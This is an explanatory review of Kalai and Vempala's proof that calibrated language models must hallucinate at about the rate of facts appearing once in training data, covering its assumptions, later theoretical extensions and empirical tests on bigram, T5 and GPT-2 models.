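# Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination in calibrated language models: reception and empirical tests

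## What does the theorem say, and what does it assume?

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text of a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. At either stage, a model may produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. In 2023, a court fined some lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained court cases a chatbot had made up.

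In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved, roughly, that if a model's output frequencies match those of its training source, it must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once, or higher. Most language models can trivially hallucinate, because they give every string some tiny probability, false strings included. The theorem adds a minimum rate. Kalai and Vempala thus identified a purely statistical cause of hallucination, which would remain whatever the model's design and even if every training document were true. Researchers have also blamed falsehoods in the training text, out-of-date text, and the way models produce one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala posted a first version of the paper online in November 2023 and presented it in June 2024 at STOC, a major conference on theoretical computer science.

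### Lunches and other arbitrary facts

The paper's running example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A good predictive phone keyboard should treat such a sentence as fairly likely, since people write similar ones, and "sandwich" is a sensible suggestion after "tuna". But a program that composes such sentences from scratch will almost always write something false, because most people did not eat most foods in most places on any given day. A language model uses the same probabilities for both tasks, and pretraining tunes them for prediction.

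Kalai and Vempala call a plausible piece of information a factoid. A true factoid is a fact, and a false factoid that a model generates is a hallucination. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no one could infer from rules or patterns in the training data, such as what a stranger ate for lunch. The inequality 572 < 120523 is instead a systematic fact, because a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can get it right even if it has never appeared in print. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts.

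For arbitrary facts, the relevant quantity is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is not in the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate it during their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur once.

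Why that works is easiest to see by removing one training example at a time. If the removed fact also occurs elsewhere in the data, it would have come as no surprise. If it occurs nowhere else, it would have been new. So the share of one-off facts measures how often a fresh draw would have been new, given the rest of the sample. Applied to facts, Kalai and Vempala call this the monofact estimate; here it is the monofact rate:

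monofact rate = (number of facts appearing exactly once in the training data) / (number of training examples)

Given a million independent examples, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass, whatever the distribution of facts.

Kalai and Vempala give three reasons why some things appear only once even in a corpus that covers much of the web. The builders of such corpora work hard to remove duplicates. In many long-tailed distributions, a constant share of items appears once however large the sample grows. Finally, documents such as public meeting notes are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats.

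### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. The familiar version for language models, confidence calibration, means that a fraction q of the answers a model gives with confidence q are correct.

The theorem assumes generative calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for any probability z, the factoids it generates with probability z also have an average probability of z in the source of its training text. The definition applies to pieces of information rather than words because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but produce mostly gibberish.

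A simple example shows how the two properties differ. Suppose there are 100 possible lunch reports, of which 10 are true, and each true report makes up 10% of the source.

- Model A generates all 100 reports equally often, 1% each. The average source frequency of those 100 reports is also 1%, so its generative calibration is perfect, and 90% of what it states is false. If it adds "I am 10% sure" to every report, its confidence calibration is perfect too. If it adds "I am 90% sure", its confidence calibration is terrible, and its generative calibration has not changed.
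- Model B repeats one true report forever and adds "I am certain". It is always right, so its confidence calibration is perfect. But that report fills 100% of its output and 10% of the source, so its generative calibration is very poor.

Miscalibration measures the gap on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, we group factoids by the probability with which the model generates them, then replace each factoid's source probability with the group's average source probability. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's own probabilities. When each group holds factoids of exactly equal model probability, model A scores 0 and model B scores 0.9.

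Calibration is a weak requirement, as Model A shows. Vempala (2025), in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called it a weak form of accuracy because any blurred version of the source distribution is calibrated to that distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a reason to expect pretraining to produce a weaker form of calibration, which concerns only the texts whose probability under the model exceeds a single threshold. This condition holds when the model and the source give those texts the same total probability. If the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down together by some factor would lower the training loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up close to calibrated in this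 sense.

There is less direct evidence. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the base model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is less so. As they point out, those plots show confidence calibration on a multiple-choice test. A model can have confidence calibration without having generative calibration.

### The bound

The simplest form of the result is Corollary 1 of the paper. With probability at least 1 − δ,

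g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The symbols are:

- g(H), the hallucination rate: the probability that the model generates a false factoid (g is the model's distribution over factoids, H the set of false ones).
- MF, the monofact rate.
- Mis, the miscalibration of the model, computed with any fixed number of groups, each holding a roughly equal share of the model's output.
- s, the sparsity of facts: there are at most e^(−s) true factoids for every false one.
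- δ, the chance of an unlucky world or an unlucky training sample, in which the inequality may fail.
- n, the number of training documents.

The learning algorithm does not appear. The inequality holds for any procedure that turns n documents into a language model.

If a training set has a million documents and 200,000 facts that appear exactly once, the monofact rate is 0.2. With one true factoid per million false ones and δ = 0.01, the sparsity term is 3 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0003, and the sampling term is √(6 ln 600 / 1,000,000), about 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore hallucinate at least 19.4% of the time. At a miscalibration of 0.05, the lower bound falls to 14.4%. Once miscalibration reaches about 0.2, the bound is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees any hallucination.

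The other two terms can also weaken the bound. With 10,000 documents and the same monofact rate, the sampling term grows to 0.062 and the lower bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate falls to 13.8%. The sparsity term is divided by δ, so it is more sensitive. With one true factoid per thousand false ones, it is 0.3, which leaves no positive lower bound. Corollary 1 therefore gives no useful bound for birthdays at this confidence level, since each has only 364 wrong dates for the right one. A later extension by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues covers birthdays, along with prompts and "I don't know" answers. The 2024 version suits facts like lunches, where person, food, place, time and reason can be combined in an enormous number of wrong ways.

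The bound also applies to each type of fact separately, with slightly larger error terms. Kalai and Vempala suggest that if half of all lunch posts occur only once, a calibrated model would hallucinate on about half of the lunch reports it generates, however often it hallucinates on other subjects.

### Why it is true

The proof reverses the order in which the facts and the training data are drawn. The natural order is to fix the facts, generate training data from them, and then train the model. Kalai and Vempala instead draw the training data first, then draw the truth of everything else at random, conditional on the data. The probabilities are the same in either order. In the reversed order, the model is complete before the truth of the unseen factoids is determined, so it can assign higher probability to the true ones only by luck.

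1. Calibration forces the model to put probability on unseen factoids. The source gives them a total probability equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model is a group-by-group average of the source, and averaging can shift probability from unseen to seen factoids only where both fall in the same group. Unseen factoids vastly outnumber seen ones, so the expected loss is tiny, at most e^(−s). A miscalibrated model can fall short by a further amount, no greater than its miscalibration.
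2. Nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. Given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, and very few are. Whatever the model picks, its expected chance of hitting an unseen truth is again at most e^(−s).
3. The two small losses add up to 2e^(−s) on average. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, turns this into 3e^(−s)/δ, with a failure probability of two thirds of δ.
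4. Good–Turing estimation replaces the missing mass, which nobody can see, with the monofact rate, which anyone with the training data can count. The price is the square-root term and the remaining third of δ.

These steps do not assume a neural network or word-by-word generation. Any distribution over whole documents can also be expressed as a set of next-word probabilities, so Kalai and Vempala reject the idea that next-word prediction is itself a statistical cause of hallucination. They allow that it may cause problems for computational reasons.

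### A calibrated model that meets the bound

Kalai and Vempala show that no proof could raise the lower bound well above the monofact rate, because they construct a calibrated model that hallucinates no more than that. Their algorithm memorises every fact in the training data and counts how many occur once. It then outputs an unseen factoid with probability equal to the monofact rate and a memorised fact otherwise, choosing uniformly at random in both cases.

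In the toy world above, suppose the training data contained 8 of the 10 true reports and the monofact rate equalled the missing mass, 0.2. The algorithm would generate each memorised report 10% of the time and divide the remaining 20% evenly among 92 unseen reports, 90 of them false. It would hallucinate 19.6% of the time and be perfectly calibrated. In general, its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate, and its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of training documents. For a million documents and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.007.

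Kalai and Vempala concede that the algorithm is inefficient and a poor language model, but its existence shows that no higher lower bound can hold for all calibrated models. Real models may still hallucinate far more often for other reasons.

### What the proof assumes

Kalai and Vempala chose an idealised setting because they reasoned that a model that hallucinates under favourable conditions will probably also do so under harsher ones. This argument holds better for some of their assumptions than for others.

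- Training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source. Good–Turing estimation relies on this. Real corpora contain duplicates, and the world changes.
- The training data contain no errors. Every false factoid is then an unseen one, which keeps the accounting simple. Errors in the data would give a model falsehoods to copy, so this assumption favours the model.
- Each document contains at most one factoid. This lets the proof treat a distribution over texts as a distribution over factoids, and many texts may still express the same one. The authors call it a convenience, but they also allow that several facts per document might make models hallucinate less, in which case the bound would not apply.
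- There is no prompt. The model simply generates text. Prompts can push the rate either way: a request to complete a sentence naming the fifteen elves of San Salami has no true completion, while a prompt that already contains the relevant facts leaves nothing to invent.
- Facts are sparse. False factoids vastly outnumber true ones, so guesses almost always miss. If half of all plausible statements were true, a model could put plenty of probability on unseen ones and be right half the time.
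- Facts are regular. Given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true, and they have equal expected probability in the source. This is the precise form of "arbitrary", and the authors call it their most important assumption.

Strict regularity fails even for lunches, because once the data show that Alexa Wilkins ate tuna at Salumeria on Tuesday, every other account of that meal becomes impossible. The paper therefore includes a looser version, in which no unseen factoid is more than r times as likely as the average unseen one, either to be true or to appear in the source. This makes the sparsity term r times larger. In the worked example, r = 100 reduces the lower bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate from 19.4% to 16.4%, and r = 1,000 removes the bound.

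People who eat the same lunch in the same place every day would make r very large. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. So the theorem weakens as facts become more predictable. This is sensible, but it means the bound for any real domain depends on r, which nobody has measured.

### Limits the authors state

The theorem does not explain invented books and articles, which were among the most notorious hallucinations when the paper appeared. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to turn up on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes, so few references should occur only once in a web-sized corpus. Kalai made the same point in *When calibration goes awry*, a 2024 conference talk, noting that the Good–Turing estimate is small for references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors come from limited model capacity,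 since a network has to store a great deal besides titles. Kalai and colleagues add that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. Better pretraining might therefore eliminate invented references without any post-training, though it could not do the same for invented facts about what someone had for lunch.

Generative calibration is also hard to measure, because it requires the total probability a model gives to a fact across all its possible wordings, which is intractable to compute for many models. Kalai and Vempala expected experiments to be easier in synthetic settings where each fact has one standard wording. They also note that real facts overlap. If Alexa Wilkins ate at Salumeria on Tuesday, it follows that she has eaten there at some point, so this second fact is not arbitrary.

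The paper's title has probably misled some readers about its scope. Kalai and Vempala write in their introduction that the result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable." The "must" in the title applies to calibrated models, and a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else.

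Good prediction alone, as training measures it, does not force a model to hallucinate either. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log 100, or under seven bits per document, which is very little for a long text. It is also useless and badly miscalibrated. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The inequality above implies that a model with no hallucinations in the worked example would have a miscalibration of at least 0.19.

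## How have theorists received the result, and which assumptions have they changed?

Some authors who cite the theorem explain it with the wrong kind of calibration. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, a 2024 review, lists hallucinations as a consequence of calibration, and describes a calibrated model as one whose confidence in a statement matches the statement's chance of being true. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, describe calibration similarly, although they tested the theorem experimentally. This property is called confidence calibration, and the theorem would be false if it assumed only this, because a model that always repeats one true report of what someone had for lunch is calibrated in this sense and never hallucinates.

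Miao and Kearns also treat the sparsity and sampling terms as negligible for realistic amounts of data. More data shrinks the sampling term, but the sparsity term does not depend on the number of documents, so it stays large for any type of fact with few wrong alternatives.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) keeps the restriction to arbitrary facts and gives the 1977 publication of *The Shining* as an example. No rule implies that date, so a model has to learn it through repetition. But the date is well known and presumably appears many times in any large corpus. If so, it adds nothing to the monofact rate, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong.

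In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues responded to the claim that no model can avoid hallucinating with a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". That heading is slightly too broad because, as they acknowledge, a base model that copies out random training documents makes no errors, though it fails at the task of pretraining, which is to estimate the distribution of text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state explicitly that hallucination is inevitable for a calibrated model when there is enough missing mass. They then ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration.

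Das and Srivastava also point out that the 2024 framework defines truth only as membership of the source. A model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates in this sense exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, makes the related complaint that Kalai and colleagues confuse fluent language with valid statements in the web summary they published with OpenAI. This does not affect the proofs, which assume an error-free source, but it matters for real web text, which contains many fluent falsehoods.

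### Hallucination as a classification error

Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues posted their generalisation in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one. Haupt (2025) summarised the idea as "limits of classification mean limits of generation" in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

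Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training source, which is error-free, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Their theorem is:

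error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − c

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, c, is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the texts the model accepts.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately.

1. Suppose the model accepts some errors. The test presents each of them with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often.
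2. Suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the source. They make up 15% of the test. The model must give rejected texts a total probability of about 30% as well, give or take c. Valid texts can absorb only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

The bound can be very tight. In the toy world with 10 true lunch reports and 90 false ones, the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%. The model that generates each report 1% of the time is below the threshold on all of them, so it rejects them all and misclassifies half of the test. Its calibration gap is zero because it accepts nothing. The theorem gives a floor of 1 − 10/90, or 89%, for its error rate, which is actually 90%. The model that repeats one true report misclassifies 45% of the test, but its calibration gap is 0.9, so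 the floor is below zero.

The theorem assumes neither sparsity nor regularity. It holds for any error-free source and any model, and the difficulty of learning the facts affects the bound through the misclassification rate. It also requires a weaker form of calibration than the 2024 version. The gap c is measured at a single threshold. If the original miscalibration is calculated by grouping texts with exactly equal model probability, c can never exceed it, because the accepted texts are then a union of whole groups.

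Pretraining should keep c small because a model with a gap could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s and rescale everything to sum to one, the slope of the training loss at s = 1 has size exactly c. Kalai and colleagues add that an auditor could estimate c by comparing how often training texts and generated texts exceed the threshold. The auditor would need a value for |E|, which is easy to find for birthdays but much harder for open-ended prose.

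*Paper close reading*, a forum commentary, finds it "a bit weird" to analyse open-ended generation as a yes-or-no problem. Its author suspects that the choice reflects how learning theorists usually state their results. That is probably right, and Kalai and colleagues say openly that they want to use what researchers already know about classification. The choice does little harm, because the proof only compares the model's existing probabilities with a threshold and never requires the model to classify anything.

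### Prompts and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues recover the monofact bound by considering questions with random answers. Each prompt has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. The source's response is sometimes that answer and sometimes "I don't know", which always counts as valid. This setup assumes a stricter form of regularity than the one in the 2024 paper.

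For a prompt that the training data never answer, the model's decisions to accept or reject each candidate are fixed before nature picks the right one. This is the same reversal as in the 2024 proof. Accepting a candidate risks accepting an error, and rejecting it risks rejecting the truth. In the test these risks balance exactly, so the model does no better than a coin toss on unseen prompts, whatever it does. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, and Good–Turing estimation replaces the missing mass with the share of training examples whose prompt receives an answer exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

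error rate ≥ monofact rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt and N is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this version of the monofact rate the singleton rate, and they leave "I don't know" answers out of the count.

Unlike the simplest 2024 bound, this one works for birthdays, because the term for the 364 wrong dates subtracts only 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. But the sampling term is large. Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the formula guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 18.0%. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is 7.7%, and with fewer than about 300,000 there is none. The subtracted terms are worst-case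 allowances, so actual rates may be much closer to 20%.

In this setting, cleaning the training data and adding honest admissions of ignorance is not enough to remove hallucinations. A calibrated model learns how often people say "I don't know", which may have little to do with which facts the model lacks. Kalai and colleagues adapt the memorising algorithm from the 2024 paper so that on unseen prompts it abstains as often as the source does and guesses the rest of the time. The adapted algorithm is still calibrated, and its error rate is again at most slightly above the monofact rate.

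In his talk, Vempala raised the obvious objection that a model could always say "I don't know" and never hallucinate. The calibration gap accounts for this case. If the source answers 60% of questions, a model that always abstains rejects all of those answers, so twice its misclassification rate is 60%. Its calibration gap is also 60%, which cancels this out, so the theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate for the model.

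The reduction also covers mistakes on systematic facts, which the 2024 theorem did not explain. A model may misclassify statements because it represents them badly, even when the data contain a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, here "out of". It therefore gives both sentences the same distribution of endings and is wrong at least half the time if the two prompts are equally common.

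They suggest a similar explanation for letter counting. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Assuming the two had similar training data, the difference lies in the model. Computational difficulty also causes errors, since no model can reliably answer questions that require breaking strong encryption. None of these errors depends on the monofact rate, which is one reason why a model may hallucinate far more often than the lower bound requires.

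### Innovation in place of calibration

Das and Srivastava return to the 2024 setting, which has no prompts, but drop the assumption of calibration. They use the innovation rate, the probability that the model generates a statement absent from its training data. Since the training data contain no errors, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that, conversely, almost every innovation is a hallucination.

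Let U be the set of unseen statements, |U| its size, and K the largest number of facts the world can contain. The proof takes a few lines.

1. Suppose the model gives some unseen statement a positive probability.
2. By regularity, every unseen statement has the same chance q of being true, given the training data.
3. The expected number of true unseen statements is q|U|. It cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|.
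4. The statement in step 1 is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, and if it is false, the model hallucinates with positive probability.

This result has little practical content on its own, because nearly all language models innovate at least slightly. The rate matters more. On average, at most a fraction K/|U| of the model's innovations are true. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ above K/|U|,

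g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

where g(H) is the hallucination rate and g(U) the innovation rate. Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and 1,000,000 unseen statements, and the model innovates 10% of the time. For δ = 0.01, the bracket is 1 − 0.001/0.01 = 0.9, so the model hallucinates at least 9% of the time.

A second bound, g(U)/(K + 1), holds with the higher probability 1 − K/|U|, here 99.9%, but for the same numbers the bound is only about 0.01%. The model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on one, which is almost certainly false.

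Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also innovates less. One advantage of the new bounds is that anyone with the training data can estimate the innovation rate by sampling outputs and looking them up, whereas miscalibration has to be estimated indirectly. Another is that Das and Srivastava need only half of the 2024 regularity assumption. They still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but not that they have equal expected probability in the source. Without the equal-probability assumption, the error term in the 2024 bound grows with the training set, and for these values of K and |U| the bound fails beyond about 1,000 documents. The innovation bound does not depend on the size of the training set.

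Das and Srivastava lose the 2024 theorem's explanation of why a model would innovate, which is that calibration forces it to put probability on unseen statements. When they connect innovation back to missing mass, they have to divide the missing mass by K + 1, because averaging probabilities to assess calibration may group a rare unseen fact with up to K memorised ones. For a calibrated model with a missing mass of 20%, δ = 0.05, and K and |U| as before, the 2024 bound with full regularity gives a floor of 16%, while the new one gives about 0.02%. The new bound recovers the old conclusion from weaker assumptions but is too small to be of much use.

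The bound still depends mainly on the regularity assumption, which does not hold for arithmetic, since a model that has learned arithmetic can write thousands of sums that never appeared in its training data and get them all right. Das and Srivastava show that under the looser, r-fold version of regularity, the subtracted term is r times larger. In the worked example, the lower bound falls from 9% to 5% when r = 5 and to zero when r = 10. They also suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true might let a model keep innovating while hallucinating less.

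Das and Srivastava tested the link between innovation and hallucination on n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1. The two rates were identical on made-up biographical records taken from Miao and Kearns. They concede that one might have expected this, since a new combination of name, birthday and employer has almost no chance of matching a real record.

Their other experiment used 2,350 distinct customer reviews of at most 20 words. They trained models with n from 2 to 7 and counted any output absent from the training reviews as an innovation. To assess hallucination, a human judge labelled about 900 outputs according to whether each could be a review, and four language models answered a similar question. For all five judges, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate across the six trained models. This also held when the researchers ignored new outputs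 very close in meaning to a training review.

Asking judges whether a text could be a review is a poor test of its truth, because a fluent complaint about a phone that never broke would pass, while a garbled sentence would fail even though it may assert nothing. The theorem concerns plausible falsehoods, and these judges were mainly detecting implausible text. Das and Srivastava could reply that this framework counts any statement the source could produce as a fact, including a possible review. Even then, n could explain much of the correlation. With a small n, a model stitches together short fragments and produces both more new text and more nonsense, while with a large n it mostly copies.

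Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models. There is good reason to doubt that it does if any new string of words counts as an innovation, because most long passages these models write are new in that sense, and many of them are true.

### Errors against breadth

Other theorists have found limits on error-free generation without using calibration. Das and Srivastava report that Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) used learning theory to prove that hallucination is inevitable, without assuming that the model is calibrated. A larger group of results builds on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, which involves no probabilities or frequencies.

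*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes the game, in which an adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection. A language is an infinite set of strings. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, eventually listing them all. After each example, the algorithm must output a string not yet shown. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs belong to the secret language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof surprised theorists because identifying the language from such examples is often impossible.

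An algorithm can win this game while producing a vanishingly small share of the language. Kalai and colleagues report that Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) established a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones, a failure called mode collapse. The model that repeats a single true lunch report is an extreme case. In the 2024 theorem, it avoids hallucinating by being miscalibrated, and in Das and Srivastava's terms, it never innovates.

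The trade-off depends on requiring the algorithm to cover the full range of the language. Kleinberg and Wei later showed that, for every countable collection of languages, an algorithm can cover half of the target language, measured by long-run density, while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

Panigrahi and colleagues let the algorithm make errors forever, as long as they make up at most a fraction β of its turns in the long run. For every β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection on which the lowest error rate an algorithm can achieve is β. For another collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. They also construct, for each β and each breadth α from 0 to one half, a collection on which β is the lowest possible error rate and α is the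 greatest possible breadth. On those collections, allowing more errors does not make greater breadth possible.

They noticed that an algorithm can make its error rate look low by repeating correct strings, even if most of the distinct strings it produces are wrong. When they banned repetition, the same hierarchy appeared.

These results are harder to apply to a trained model than the monofact bound is. The adversary may choose the worst order of examples, and the guarantees concern behaviour in the limit, so they give no error rate for a particular corpus. The hierarchy of error rates also requires uncountable collections of languages. If a computer program can define each language in a collection, the collection is countable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result guarantees an algorithm that eventually stops making errors.

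## Do models hallucinate more when more of their facts appear only once?

*PhantomBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of nonexistent concepts, calls it well established that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their pretraining data. In its tests, models behaved much the same way on invented concepts as on rare real ones. These findings are consistent with the theorem but don't test it, because the theorem concerns the share of facts that appear exactly once in a whole corpus. That share is very hard to count for web text, so anyone who wants to vary it has to build the corpus.

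In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether models hallucinate more when more of their facts appear only once. They posted the paper in February 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 February 2026.

### Film facts and biographies

Their first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Das and Srivastava later reused this design. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year of a film in the IMDb database. A generated list that matched no real film counted as a hallucination.

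To control the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns drew the number of copies of each fact from a long-tailed Pareto distribution, then sampled 5,000 training examples from those copies. The shape parameter γ sets the length of the tail. The chance that a fact gets more than ten times the minimum number of copies is 10^(−γ), which is 10% when γ = 1 and 1% when γ = 2. When γ is low, copies of a few facts fill most of the training set, and not many facts appear only once. When γ is high, facts have similar numbers of copies, and most of those sampled appear only once. Gaussian and Poisson distributions gave a much narrower range of monofact rates.

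In Miao and Kearns's experiments, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50% as the monofact rate rose from about 0% to 100%. At the top of that range, the hallucination rate was about 50 percentage points below the monofact rate, which the theorem allows only if the models were badly miscalibrated. With 5,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the bound's sampling term is about 0.08, and its sparsity term is negligible because there are so many wrong combinations of actors, titles and directors. Miscalibration must therefore have been at least about 0.42. Consistent with this, Miao and Kearns found that models trained on data with more monofacts were more miscalibrated.

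The limits of bigram models offer another, simpler explanation for the trend. A bigram model can only join pairs that appeared in training, so all its hallucinations splice together real films. It chooses the year from the genre alone, so it may give a film the year of another film in the same genre, however often the right year appeared in training. When a few films dominate the data, most pairs come from those films and wrong splices are rarer. The number of splices also depends on how many films share a director or genre, which is not a factor in the theorem. Miao and Kearns report that models using more of the preceding context hallucinated less when other factors stayed the same, so some of the errors came from the weakness of bigram models. The overall relationship with the monofact rate persisted.

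Their second set of experiments used two sizes each of two pretrained neural networks from 2019, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 10,000 fictional biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and wrote them up using several templates. They then sampled these biographies according to Pareto distributions to create training sets with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%.

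They measured how often a model hallucinated when it wrote freely, and how often it was inaccurate when it completed a prompt such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". These can differ, since a model may recall a birthday when prompted but still invent people when it writes freely. T5-Small learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled facts more accurately when the monofact rate was low, and the larger models gave consistent results.

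### A measurable substitute for miscalibration

Miscalibration compares a model with the true source of its training data, which experimenters know only when they have built the source themselves. Miao and Kearns therefore derived a version of the bound that uses an empirical Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. They sort statements into bins according to the probability the model gives them. The first bin covers probabilities from 0.9 to 1, the next from 0.81 to 0.9, and so on. They then compare how observed statements and the model's output are distributed across the bins. If the two sets of shares are P and Q, the divergence is

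KL = sum over bins of P(bin) × ln(P(bin)/Q(bin))

By Pinsker's inequality, the kind of distance used in the theorem, half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, is at most √(KL/2). For example, if two bins have observed shares of 50% each and model shares of 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is about 0.020, so the distance can be at most about 0.101, and it is actually 0.1.

A model that copies out random training examples never hallucinates, whatever the monofact rate. It matches the training frequencies exactly, so its divergence from them is zero, though its divergence from the true source can be large. A lower bound equal to the monofact rate minus only the divergence from the training frequencies would therefore be wrong for this model.

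### Repeating examples on purpose

Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less than the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns tried to exploit this by repeating selected training examples (upweighting) so that the model becomes overconfident in them. They counted the repetition as part of the training procedure, so the monofact rate of the original sample stayed the same. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds for any procedure that starts from independently drawn documents.

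For the bigram models, they upweighted some of the training examples by adding one to the count of every pair in them. Upweighting 312 of the 5,000 examples (about 6%) halved hallucination in some cases, and the effects were largest at high monofact rates. Miscalibration returned to its original level as the number of upweighted examples approached 5,000, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

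They then trained T5-Small on biographies with a monofact rate of 27.65%. In the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while hallucination fell by about 40%. The other models responded differently depending on when the upweighting took place:

| Model | Late upweighting | Early upweighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Hallucination fell by about 40% | Little or no change | Little or no change |
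| T5-Large | Hallucination fell | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium | Hallucination rose | Hallucination fell by 8–10% | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Large | Hallucination rose | Hallucination fell by 8–10% | Little or no change |

Miao and Kearns suspect that the difference arises because T5 has an encoder that processes its input in both directions, whereas GPT-2 processes text only from left to right. But the two models also had different pretraining, so these experiments cannot isolate the cause. Most current chatbots are decoder-only, like GPT-2, so the 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide to them than the 40% reduction.

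The theorem is compatible with every result in the table. Extra miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but the actual rate can still go up.

After late upweighting, T5-Small's inaccuracy dipped slightly and then settled near its previous level, so Miao and Kearns conclude that the method does not compromise accuracy. Without upweighting, however, inaccuracy continued to fall slowly, so the upweighted model ended up less accurate than it would have been with ordinary training.

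Repeating 15% of examples five times in the final stage gave the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Some configurations that needed more computation cut hallucination by up to 62%, using 2.5 times the usual amount.

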